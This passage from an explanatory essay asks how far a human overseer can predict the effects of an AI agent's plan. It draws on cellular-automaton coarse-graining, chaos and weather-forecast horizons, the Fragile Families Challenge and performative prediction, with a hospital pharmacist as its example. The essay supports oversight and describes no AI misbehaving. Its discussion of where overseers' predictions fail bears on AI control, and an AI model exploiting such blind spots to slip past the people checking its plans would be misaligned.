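An overseer who cannot predict every detail of a process may still be able to predict a simpler description of it. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that keeps only some large-scale quantities. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested coarse-graining on all 256 of Wolfram's rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), and gave fuller results in a 2006 paper.

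They divided the row into blocks of equal length, gave each block a simpler label, and looked for a simpler rule that predicted later labels from earlier ones alone. For every starting row, running the original rule and then labelling the result had to give exactly the same labels as labelling that row first and then running the simpler rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 only if all three cells were 1.

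| Step | Cells under Rule 146 | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `000 111 111 111 000` | `0 1 1 1 0` |
| 3 | `101 010 111 010 101` | `0 0 1 0 0` |

The labels follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. A solid run of L ones therefore loses one at each end at every step, so its length after t steps is given by a simple formula, L − 2t, until none are left. Here three labels become one after one step of Rule 128, which corresponds to three steps of Rule 146.

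The labels do not distinguish between the blocks 000, 010 and 101. Replacing one of these blocks with another at the start can cause changes that spread without limit through the detailed pattern, but the labels stay the same. In other cases, the discarded details make no difference in the long run even to the detailed pattern.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. The number of possible labellings grows very quickly with the length of the blocks, and they suspect they failed only because they lacked the computing power to search further.

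The figure of 240 is less encouraging than it sounds, because many of these rules were already simple and some of the simpler descriptions contain almost no information. Rule 110, for instance, never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If we label a block of five cells 1 when it contains this pattern and 0 otherwise, every label after the starting row is 0. This prediction is always right, but we learn almost nothing from it about what Rule 110 does, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. They also found descriptions of Rule 110 that discard only irrelevant details, but these are no easier to predict in the long run. *Prediction* (2010) therefore overstates their result when it reports that Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable".

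Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton designed by Albert and Culik, which has 14 possible values per cell. The full automaton can imitate any other, but a description of it with four values tracks three kinds of lasting structure and never changes. The original design left part of the rule unspecified, so Israeli and Goldenfeld had some freedom in filling it in. Still, the example shows that a system can be unpredictable in general while some of its visible features are completely predictable.

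### When a single quantity is hard to predict

The pharmacist wants to know about shortages, costs and perhaps a few other quantities, not every detail. This helps only if those quantities are easier to predict than the whole process, and even a few quantities can be very hard to predict. Predicting Rule 110, for example, is P-complete even if the only question is whether one particular cell will be 1.

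Some quantities can be predicted from a system's rules. In Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, each 1 is a car and each 0 is an empty space. A car moves one place to the right if that place is empty, and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that a description with three values, for empty road, flowing traffic and jams, captures the large-scale pattern. We can also limit the number of moving cars without running a simulation. If 60 cars share a circular road with 100 places, at most 40 can move at any step, because each moving car needs its own empty place.

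Other quantities depend on details that have no such structure. Suppose the hospital's software runs a long calculation each night to decide which of 40 wards receives its delivery first. An hour's difference in delivery rarely matters, and if the calculation treats the wards evenly, each comes first about nine times a year, so the pharmacist can estimate shortages without predicting the nightly result. But suppose the plan also has the software cancel the old supplier's contract if the same ward comes first three nights in a row. A large and irreversible effect then depends on a detail that she may be unable to predict without running the calculation.

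A quantity is therefore likely to be irreducible when a small, hard-to-predict detail can trigger a large change in it. An overseer can look for such triggers and ask the agent to remove them. In this example, the agent could cancel the contract on a fixed date.

This also affects how much we can infer from Israeli and Goldenfeld's results. They looked for any description that made a system predictable, whereas the pharmacist has to start from the quantities she cares about. However, they had to take each rule as it was, and she can refuse a plan until the agent rewrites it to make those quantities predictable, although nobody can rewrite how the suppliers and staff behave.

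### Undecidability in the physical world

A plan's effects also depend on physical processes, and some idealised physical systems can imitate a Turing machine. In 1990, the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that even a single particle moving through a suitably shaped force field can do this. Deciding whether the particle ever reaches a given region can then be equivalent to the halting problem.

Constructions like this store the machine's tape in the digits of the particle's position. For example, if the squares to the right of the machine's head read 1, 0, 1, 1, one coordinate is 0.1011 in binary. Moving along the tape means doubling or halving the coordinates. An endless tape fits into a small space, but each further square halves the distance between the positions for a 0 and a 1. In a box one metre wide, that distance is smaller than a proton by the fiftieth square.

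No real particle's position is stable to that precision. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) examines how a small random disturbance at every step affects such a system's long-run statistics, such as the fraction of time the system spends in each region. Earlier work had found simple systems, each with one changing quantity, whose long-run statistics no program can calculate.

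Braverman and colleagues proved that noise removes this obstacle for systems that stay within a bounded region and have a fixed number of variables. For almost every level of noise, a program can calculate the long-run statistics to any accuracy. If the system has only one possible set of long-run statistics and each step is quick to compute, the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the accuracy required. With bell-curve noise and a further technical condition, extra digits finer than the noise level take even less time to compute.

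Roughly speaking, noise makes states that are very close to each other indistinguishable. For a particle on a track one metre long, noise of about a millimetre leaves around 1,000 distinguishable positions, equivalent to about ten bits of memory. Braverman and colleagues suggest, but have not proved in general, that a noisy system can compute about as much as a computer with the equivalent amount of memory. If they are right, a system with a thousand such particles has about as much memory as the one-kilobyte computer discussed earlier. Its long-run behavior would be decidable but could still take far too long to calculate.

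An overseer can also answer only some questions with long-run statistics. Suppose a working infusion pump has a 10% chance of failing each day, and a broken one has a 40% chance of being repaired. In the long run, the pump is broken 20% of the time, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, but the overseer can't tell from this figure whether it will be broken on day 300. The noise that makes the average computable also makes the pump's state on a particular day harder to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state similarly make it harder to predict the state on a given day.

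Digital computers are an important exception. Braverman and colleagues note that an ordinary computer can reliably imitate a Turing machine despite noise, as long as it can keep adding memory. Small disturbances do not erase its data, because it does not store them in ever finer digits of one quantity. Their theorems do not cover a machine that grows in this way, and random delays to deliveries do not make the hospital's ordering software any easier to analyze. An overseer is therefore much more likely to encounter undecidability in a plan's software than in the physical movement of goods, and even in software it affects only questions without a deadline.

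## How far ahead does chaos let anyone see?

On day 1, nobody can tell the pharmacist whether snow will block the new supplier's road on day 23. Because the weather is chaotic, small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until a forecast is no better than a guess. How long this takes depends mainly on how fast the errors grow, and better instruments extend that time less than one might expect.

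### The prediction horizon

A simple chaotic system takes a number between 0 and 1 and, at every step, multiplies it by ten and drops the whole-number part. Suppose we have measured the starting number as 0.58273 but don't know any later digits. The next four numbers then begin 0.8273, 0.273, 0.73 and 0.3, and the fifth could be anything. We know the rule exactly, and it involves no chance, but each step makes our error ten times larger.

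The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast small errors grow. If two starting states differ by a tiny amount ε, they differ by about εe<sup>λt</sup> after a time t. If errors grow tenfold per step, λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per step. A system is chaotic if λ is positive and the system stays within a bounded region.

The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast's error exceeds what its user can tolerate. If δ is the largest tolerable error, the horizon T is the time at which εe<sup>λT</sup> equals δ. Solving for T gives:

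T = ln(δ/ε) ÷ λ

Making ε ten times smaller adds ln 10 ÷ λ to the horizon, however precise the measurement already was. In the example, each extra digit adds one step. The climate science blog RealClimate (2008) says that even with a perfect model, halving the initial error extends a useful weather forecast by only one doubling time. If errors double every three days, each tenfold improvement in instrument accuracy adds about ten days.

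The formula is approximate and applies only while errors are small, because errors stop growing once two forecasts differ as much as two randomly chosen states. One system can also have several horizons. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* couples a fast chaotic system to a slow one and calculates how the horizon for the slow part changes with the error a user will tolerate.

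### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a horizon from simple geometry. Three round disks stand near the top of a pinball table, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. The ball bounces between them, and we are slightly wrong about its path:

1. If the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b, the ball hits the disk's surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
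2. If we are wrong about b by a small amount db, we are wrong about θ by dθ = db ÷ (R cos θ). This is at least db ÷ R, because cos θ is never more than 1.
3. The ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so we are wrong about its new direction by 2dθ.
4. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By then, we are wrong about its path by at least 2L × dθ, which is at least (2L ÷ R) × db.
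5. With these measurements, 2L ÷ R = 5, so each bounce makes the error at least five times larger.

If the initial error is 10<sup>−10</sup> m, about the width of an atom, it grows to at least 5<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> m, or 2.4 cm, after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, we would reach this point after four bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate therefore extends the prediction by only eight bounces.

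Heninger assumes a flat table without friction, perfectly round disks, and collisions that neither add nor remove energy. He also assumes that we know the ball's initial velocity exactly. He argues that a real table would be even harder to predict, and errors in the velocity would certainly add to the difficulty.

His reason for stopping at the width of an atom is weaker. He says Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely, but for an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the principle would allow a position more than ten million times finer. Heat and vibration would interfere long before that limit was reached. Even if they didn't, the extra precision would add only about ten more bounces, so the correction barely affects his conclusion about prediction. Whether the ball's unpredictability also limits how well a superintelligence could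 play is a separate question.

### Lorenz's limit on weather forecasts

According to the formula, enough extra digits can extend the horizon to any length. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather is harder to predict than this. He proposed that in some fluids with motions of many sizes, the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (reprinted in Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, distinguish this absolute barrier from the ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions that all chaotic systems have.

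The barrier arises because errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors take five days to spread from weather patterns 500 km across to patterns 1,000 km across, three days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and 60% as long for each smaller step as for the one above it. If we measure everything down to about 30 km, errors take 5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + 0.65 days, or about 11.5, to reach the 1,000 km patterns. Measuring still smaller motions adds less and less time, and the total never exceeds 12.5 days.

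Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, gave rough figures for how fast forecast errors grow in the real atmosphere. Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the larger patterns. These errors then double every three days, so the temperature error would reach eight degrees around day ten. Lorenz concluded that forecasts of day-to-day weather have an absolute limit of a few weeks.

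The limit on weather forecasting is usually put at two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the limit is a hypothesis and should not be treated as universal. Later simulations cited by Vonich and Hakim give somewhat longer limits. In one, making the initial errors in today's forecasts ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others, which started from almost identical states, errors levelled off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them.

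Researchers also disagree about how often small motions cause forecasts to fail. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were in the largest patterns. They suggest that these errors may often limit forecasts. If so, better observations could still help with many of today's failures, even if Lorenz was right about the final limit.

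### Month-long forecasts made with hindsight

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on decades of weather records have matched or beaten physics-based models on many measures for forecasts up to about ten days ahead. They also run tens of thousands of times faster, which makes new experiments possible.

Vonich and Hakim used one of these networks, GraphCast, to look for starting states that lead to unusually good forecasts. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and they reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a longer experiment with 61 starting times, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and retained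 some skill for 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather of the following weeks to find the right starting states, so these were not real forecasts. They say that finding such states in advance remains an open problem. Their method also reached the limit that the horizon formula describes. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, it could not usefully adjust forecasts beyond 14 days, because the necessary changes became too small to represent accurately. They had to switch to 64-bit numbers, which hold 29 more binary digits. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so each extra binary digit adds roughly a day to the horizon.

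Vonich and Hakim nevertheless infer that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least 30 days, and that small-scale errors may affect them only weakly. But the adjustments may partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They accept that some of the improvement is specific to GraphCast, but note that Pangu-Weather could use only part of each adjusted state.

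Another objection is that these networks lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's limit depends, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In a network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. This network also predicted the slow variables much better than one trained on everything.

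Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. With a step of one hour instead of 24, small errors grew much faster, and the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. This comparison is less conclusive, because taking 24 times as many steps can also add more of the network's own errors.

If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, it may be easier to make GraphCast follow a month of real weather than to predict the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim's result would then show less about the atmosphere than they suggest. But GraphCast had to match real weather rather than another simulation, so it must represent the large-scale patterns fairly well.

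*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models that produce many possible forecasts at once, using a single starting date and 50 forecasts from each model. In all four, errors spread to larger patterns over time, as theory predicts. The paper also reports that the models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. At a scale of about 400 km, though, this finding comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM, whose initial errors were unusually small and did not grow as expected. In the other three, errors at that scale were already at full size when the forecast began, so they could not grow further.

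An overseer who uses a learned world model should therefore estimate its prediction horizon by comparing its earlier forecasts with what actually happened. This is a better test than running the model from two slightly different starting states and checking whether the results agree, because that only shows how errors grow in the model, and they may grow much faster in the world.

### Why averages can be easier to forecast

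Chaos destroys information about where a system started, but the system still follows the same rule. In the multiply-by-ten example, knowing five digits of the starting number doesn't help predict the hundredth number. Yet for almost every starting number, half of the results are above 0.5 in the long run. A forecaster in London cannot predict whether it will snow on a particular day next January but can be confident that January will be colder than July, because London gets less sunlight in January.

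Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first concerns what will happen at a particular time, such as whether next winter will be colder than usual. This may be possible if the weather depends on something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature. The second concerns how the statistics of the weather would change under different conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. This doesn't require predicting the order in which storms arrive.

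Averages can still be unpredictable. Lorenz thought that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten. He also described systems with two or more possible climates, where chance may determine which one prevails. An overseer who relies on an average therefore has to consider whether the conditions that produced it will last.

Judd and Smith (2001) showed in *Indistinguishable States I* that even with a perfect model and an endless record of slightly inaccurate observations, many starting states remain consistent with the evidence, so forecasts must be expressed as probabilities. Forecasters usually get these by running many slightly different versions of the model in parallel, as Weisheimer (2023) describes in teaching slides for the European weather centre ECMWF.

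The pharmacist can combine both kinds of information. Suppose snow closes the supplier's road on 3% of January days. On day 1, 3% is about the best estimate she can get for day 23. On day 20, a weather forecast might raise it to 40% or reduce it to almost zero.

### Which parts of a plan are chaotic?

Chaos does not affect every part of a plan. The hospital's ordering software, for example, produces the same orders from the same records every time. The weather does affect deliveries, but a one-day road closure makes no difference to a ward with four days of spare stock. Heninger observes that professional pinball players similarly limit the effects of chaos. They keep the ball away from the disks by catching it on the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them. In some chaotic systems, frequent small corrections can also greatly reduce the need for a long forecast.

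People often call markets, traffic and brains chaotic too, but the evidence is uneven. Testing for chaos directly means starting a system from two nearly identical states and measuring how fast they separate. This is easy with equations on a computer, but nobody can run the same trading day twice. Irregular data alone are weak evidence of chaos because random noise also produces them. The distinction matters to forecasters because better measurements of a market's present state can improve short forecasts if the market is chaotic, but not if its movements are pure noise.

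AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page offered as a starting point for discussion, reviews several of these systems. The table lists the page's estimates alongside the figures for pinball and the weather.

| System | How fast errors grow | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball between three disks | At least fivefold per bounce | Follows from geometry, for an idealised table |
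| Large-scale weather | Double every two to four days | Many simulations agree |
| Neurons | About 2.7-fold, typically in less than a second | Chaotic in some conditions but not in others |
| Flow of rock deep in the Earth | About 2.7-fold, probably in 100,000 years or more | Possibly chaotic |
| Traffic, food webs, markets | No estimate | Plausible, but hard to prove |

Calling a system chaotic is not very informative without the rate at which small errors grow. The flow of rock beneath a hospital may be chaotic, but it can be predicted much further ahead than any plan extends.

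The main argument that traffic is chaotic is that engineers often model it with equations from fluid mechanics. City planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, which makes chaos less likely. In food webs, researchers find it hard to separate chaos among the species from the effects of a changing environment. AI Impacts thinks some chaos in markets is likely, but suspects that traders hinder prediction more than chaos does, by looking for patterns and responding to them.

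The evidence for chaos is better in brains, at least at the level of cells. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, although recordings of the whole brain rarely allow researchers to tell chaos from noise. AI Impacts argues that where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching it within about a second. It also acknowledges that some human behavior is clearly predictable. A nurse can arrive for the night shift as expected even though her neurons may be unpredictable from one second to the next. The pharmacist therefore needs records of the wards' orders to find out how far ahead she can predict them, since she can't work that out from how fast errors grow in a neuron.

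### Can an agent know its own horizon?

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, a short preprint from December, Ganguly (2025) claims that no consistent reasoning system can compute its own prediction horizon for every deterministic environment with a positive Lyapunov exponent. This horizon is the longest time for which the system's predictions stay within the tolerance from every possible starting state. To compute it, the system would have to check its predictions at every future time, which Ganguly compares to the halting problem, and prove facts about its own reasoning, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem restricts.

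The preprint only sketches a proof, and the sketch never translates halting questions into questions about horizons, as a reduction must. Ganguly's formula also implies that the error eventually exceeds the tolerance. For any one starting state, an agent with an exact model of the environment could therefore always reach an answer by checking one moment after another.

A correct proof may still exist. An environment could have a separate starting state for each whole number n, with the agent's prediction failing from that state if a certain Turing machine stops within n steps. Anyone who could always tell whether the prediction holds for every n could solve the halting problem. But like the theorem about harm, this result would cover all environments at once, and a particular environment can be much easier. In the multiply-by-ten example, anyone who knows five digits also knows exactly how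 far ahead they can predict.

Forecasters estimate how far ahead they can predict from experience. Hassanzadeh and colleagues, for example, compared Pangu-Weather's forecasts with weather records and arrived at 9.3 days. Such an estimate is not a proof and may be wrong in conditions unlike those in the records. Ganguly's preprint recommends probabilistic checks or checks by someone outside the system, which is compatible with this approach.

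### Approving a plan that runs past the horizon

A prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no longer useful. A five-day weather forecast can be useful even though nobody can forecast the whole month. Chaos sets the longest possible horizon, but a poor model may fail much sooner.

On day 1, she can approve the early steps of the plan and postpone her decision on step 10, which switches intensive care to the new system on day 23. If she decides on day 20, her forecast will cover the switch and the first deliveries after it. This works only if the decision can wait and the old supplier can continue in the meantime.

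If she has to decide everything on day 1, she needs a judgment that does not depend on which days it snows. The 3% figure may be enough for an ordinary ward, but for the sedative in intensive care she would want a bound. If snow can stretch the longest wait from four days to six, reordering at 200 vials is no longer enough, but reordering at 280 leaves at least 280 − 6 × 40 = 40 vials. This bound holds on day 23 as well as on day 2, provided that no wait exceeds six days and intensive care uses no more than 40 vials a day.

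## How predictable are the people and institutions a plan acts on?

Reordering the sedative at 280 vials covers a six-day wait only if intensive care never uses more than 40 vials a day, a figure the pharmacist took from her own hospital's records. Suppose a hospital in the next town closes its intensive care unit for repairs on day 15 and sends its patients to hers. Use rises to 60 vials a day, or 360 over six days, and the unit could end up 80 short.

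Her model includes wards, drugs, deliveries and snow, but no other hospital, so neither a faster computer nor better measurements would have helped her predict what happened. She could have learned the missing fact by calling the next town, but only if she had thought to do so.

She can partly allow for causes she hasn't thought of. If four of the hospital's last fifty system changes led to a shortage for any reason, 8% is a sensible first estimate of the risk this time, and it includes causes nobody would have listed. The estimate is rough, because four in fifty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. It also depends on this change resembling the earlier ones, and she can't use it to work out what to fix.

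### The Fragile Families Challenge

Even very detailed records of people's lives leave out a great deal. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of thousands of American families who had a child around 2000. Researchers collected information from parents, children and teachers between the child's birth and age 9. The Challenge's 160 teams used this information to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training. To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 recorded facts about each child, and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from.

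The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back, using a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. According to slides from the US child health institute NICHD (2024), the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that the squared error was 19% smaller than it would be from predicting the average, which makes the typical error only about 10% smaller (√0.81 = 0.9).

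The best models were also only slightly more accurate than a simple one with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. Thousands of further facts and modern machine learning added little accuracy. Sara McLanahan, whose study supplied the data, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables.

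Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find the reasons. Some children's lives had changed after the last measurement at age 9. One girl's father died and her mother became depressed, and she later dropped out of school. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for one boy, but he got 1.75 because that term he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. In other cases, the survey had not recorded circumstances that already existed at the time. A girl who did much better than predicted had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning. Another girl said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

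These stories are plausible, but people can usually find an explanation once they know how things turned out. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this risk by not telling the main interviewer what the model had predicted or what grades the child had reported. But they chose many children because their grades were surprising, so the interviews don't show how common each kind of cause is.

They also divide a forecast's expected squared error into two parts. The first is irreducible error. Children for whom all 12,942 recorded facts are the same will still have different grades, and no method can tell them apart using those facts alone. The second is learning error, which comes from misjudging the average grade of such a group. It can be large because almost all of the possible groups contain no real children. Even if each fact were a yes or no, there would be 2<sup>12942</sup> possible combinations,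 far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

A more capable AI could reduce the learning error, but it would need new information to reduce the irreducible error. We can't tell from the R² of 0.19 how much of the remaining error is of each kind, so it is not a permanent limit on how well anyone could predict grades. The irreducible error also depends on the task, and would be smaller if the survey asked about neighbours or if the forecast were made one month ahead instead of six years. Most of the pharmacist's plan requires looking only a few weeks ahead, so events like a parent's death are less of a risk to it, though one resignation in a small pharmacy could have a similar effect.

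### Individuals, groups and averages

A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. About 6% of the families in the Challenge's training data suffered an eviction. Suppose a model picks out a tenth of the families, and 20% of them will be evicted, compared with 4.4% of the rest. The model's R² is only about 0.04, because most of the families it picks out will keep their homes. Yet a charity with limited money would be much better off knowing which families are more than four times as likely as the rest to need help. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* adds that R² is hard to compare between outcomes with different base rates, such as eviction at 6% and job loss at 21%.

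Averages over many people can also be predictable when individual lives are not. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tested how well machine learning predicts a person's age at death. The best method had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions were between 76 and 82, so it hardly distinguished people who died young from those who lived long. Life insurers can still price their policies because they only need to know roughly how many customers will die each year.

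This works only if people's differences mostly cancel out. Suppose each of the hospital's 400 nurses has a 20% chance of ignoring the new ordering instructions. If they decide independently, the number who ignore them will be between 64 and 96 about 95% of the time. But if all ten nurses on each ward copy the ward manager, and each manager independently has a 20% chance of ignoring the instructions, the average is still 80 but the range widens to roughly 30 to 130, so the pharmacist can rely on the average much less.

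The Challenge is weak evidence for or against our ability to predict averages. The families with held-back outcomes came from the same study and the same years as the others, so the scoring barely tested predictions of the average. Participants didn't have to forecast the average grades of children born ten years later, or of children whose schools had just changed their teaching. The pharmacist's problem is closer to the second case, because the plan changes the conditions under which her records were made.

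A forecast that does well on old records can therefore do badly in use. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool sold by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information made old cases easy to recognise, but it isn't available yet when a hospital wants a warning before treatment starts.

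### When people react to a forecast

A forecast can change what people do, though it can't change whether it snows. If the pharmacist announces that many wards will hoard drugs, other wards may start hoarding too. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect makes economic forecasting impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that people act on any forecast that carries authority, and their actions change the outcome it was supposed to predict. A forecast can make itself false, as when a traffic service reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it, or make itself true, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently.

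Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, replied that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose that when the pharmacist forecasts that a share p of the wards will hoard, a share 0.3 + 0.5p do. A forecast of 30% leads 45% of the wards to hoard, and a corrected forecast of 45% leads 52.5% to hoard. The forecast comes true when p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6, so she can announce that 60% will hoard and be right.

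The same argument works for any continuous reaction, meaning one in which a very small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump:

1. Let R(p) be the share who act when the forecast is p. Both p and R(p) are between 0 and 1.
2. At p = 0, R(p) cannot be below the forecast. At p = 1, it cannot be above it.
3. If R has no jumps, it must equal the forecast somewhere in between.
4. At that point, R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true after its publication.

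Grunberg and Modigliani's proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it, so they were too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties in predicting social events would exist even if nobody heard the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe her. If the pharmacist's forecast influences the wards only half as much as she thinks, the share who hoard is 0.3 + 0.25p, where p is the share she forecasts. When she forecasts 60%, only 45% hoard. The correct forecast would have been 40%.

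She may be able to learn this by trial and error. With the original reaction, each correction halves the distance to 60%. But she plans to change supplier only once, and wards that have heard three different forecasts may stop listening to them.

The assumption of continuity is also doubtful. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a 1995 argument by Henshel that social reactions are rarely continuous, so the 1954 result rarely applies. Institutions often act on thresholds. Suppose the hospital's director will ration drugs if more than half the wards are forecast to hoard, and that 20% of wards hoard with rationing and 70% without it. Any forecast up to 50% then leads to 70% hoarding, and any higher forecast leads to 20%, so no single figure can come true. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist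 even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Other reactions allow any one of several forecasts to come true. If wards hoard only when they expect most others to, then either "no ward will hoard" or "every ward will hoard" may come true if people believe it. Palacio-Vera gives bank runs as an example. In such a case, the forecaster is really deciding what will happen rather than discovering it, because the outcome depends on which forecast she publishes.

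### Forecasts that are accurate but unhelpful

Later work, known as performative prediction, treats the forecast as one of the causes of the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that randomising the forecast can work even when people's reaction to it jumps suddenly. In the rationing example, the pharmacist could announce 50% about three times in five and 51% the rest of the time. Over many repetitions, her average forecast and the average share of wards that hoard would both be about 50%. Perdomo proves that a computer can find such forecasts efficiently, even if nobody knows in advance how people will react.

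This is an answer to Morgenstern, but it wouldn't help the pharmacist much. The computer has to learn from many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, but she has only one change of supplier to observe. Even with the right mixture, the share on any one occasion would be either 70% or 20%. If the wards can cope with 20% hoarding but not with 70%, she needs to know which will happen.

Perdomo is equally doubtful about the value of such forecasts. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a slightly higher figure is right on average, but her forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss. If she had announced 0% or 100% instead, the outcome would have matched her forecast 99% of the time.

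A forecaster can therefore become more accurate either by learning how people behave or by changing how they behave, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. They call a forecasting model stable if it is the best available for the data that its own use produces. A stable model is not necessarily optimal, which would require it to do at least as well as any other model when each is judged on the data its own use produces.

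In the hoarding example, suppose somebody rewards a forecaster for accuracy by counting each ward as 1 if it hoards and 0 if it doesn't, then averaging the squared difference from the forecast. If she announces 60%, then 60% of the wards hoard and the average error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she announces 100%, then 80% hoard and the error is 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The false forecast scores better and also increases hoarding. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not one that comes true exactly.

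An overseer can avoid part of this problem by keeping a forecast from the people it concerns, but her own reaction can still change the outcome. If the pharmacist overseeing the agent refuses its plan because it forecasts a shortage, the shortage won't happen and the forecast will look wrong. She should ask what would happen *if she approved the plan*, so that her decision can't make the forecast wrong.

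She can't hide the plan itself, because step 6 sends instructions to all the wards, and staff may react to those as strongly as to any forecast. The first ward to switch on day 12 will give her some evidence of how staff react. But staff on a ward that switches alone have no reason to fear that the other 39 wards will empty the shelves first, so they may behave differently than they would a week later.

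### Effects that nobody can foresee

The plan will also affect people who never hear of it. If a delivery moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, the lorry holds up different drivers, and some of them get home at different times. Over the following years, some couples will conceive at slightly different moments and so have different children than they otherwise would have. Those children will have descendants, and the consequences may continue for as long as there are people.

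*Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), by the philosopher James Lenman, uses this kind of case against consequentialism. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. He argues that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, and people can foresee only a tiny fraction of them, nobody has much reason to believe that any act is right.

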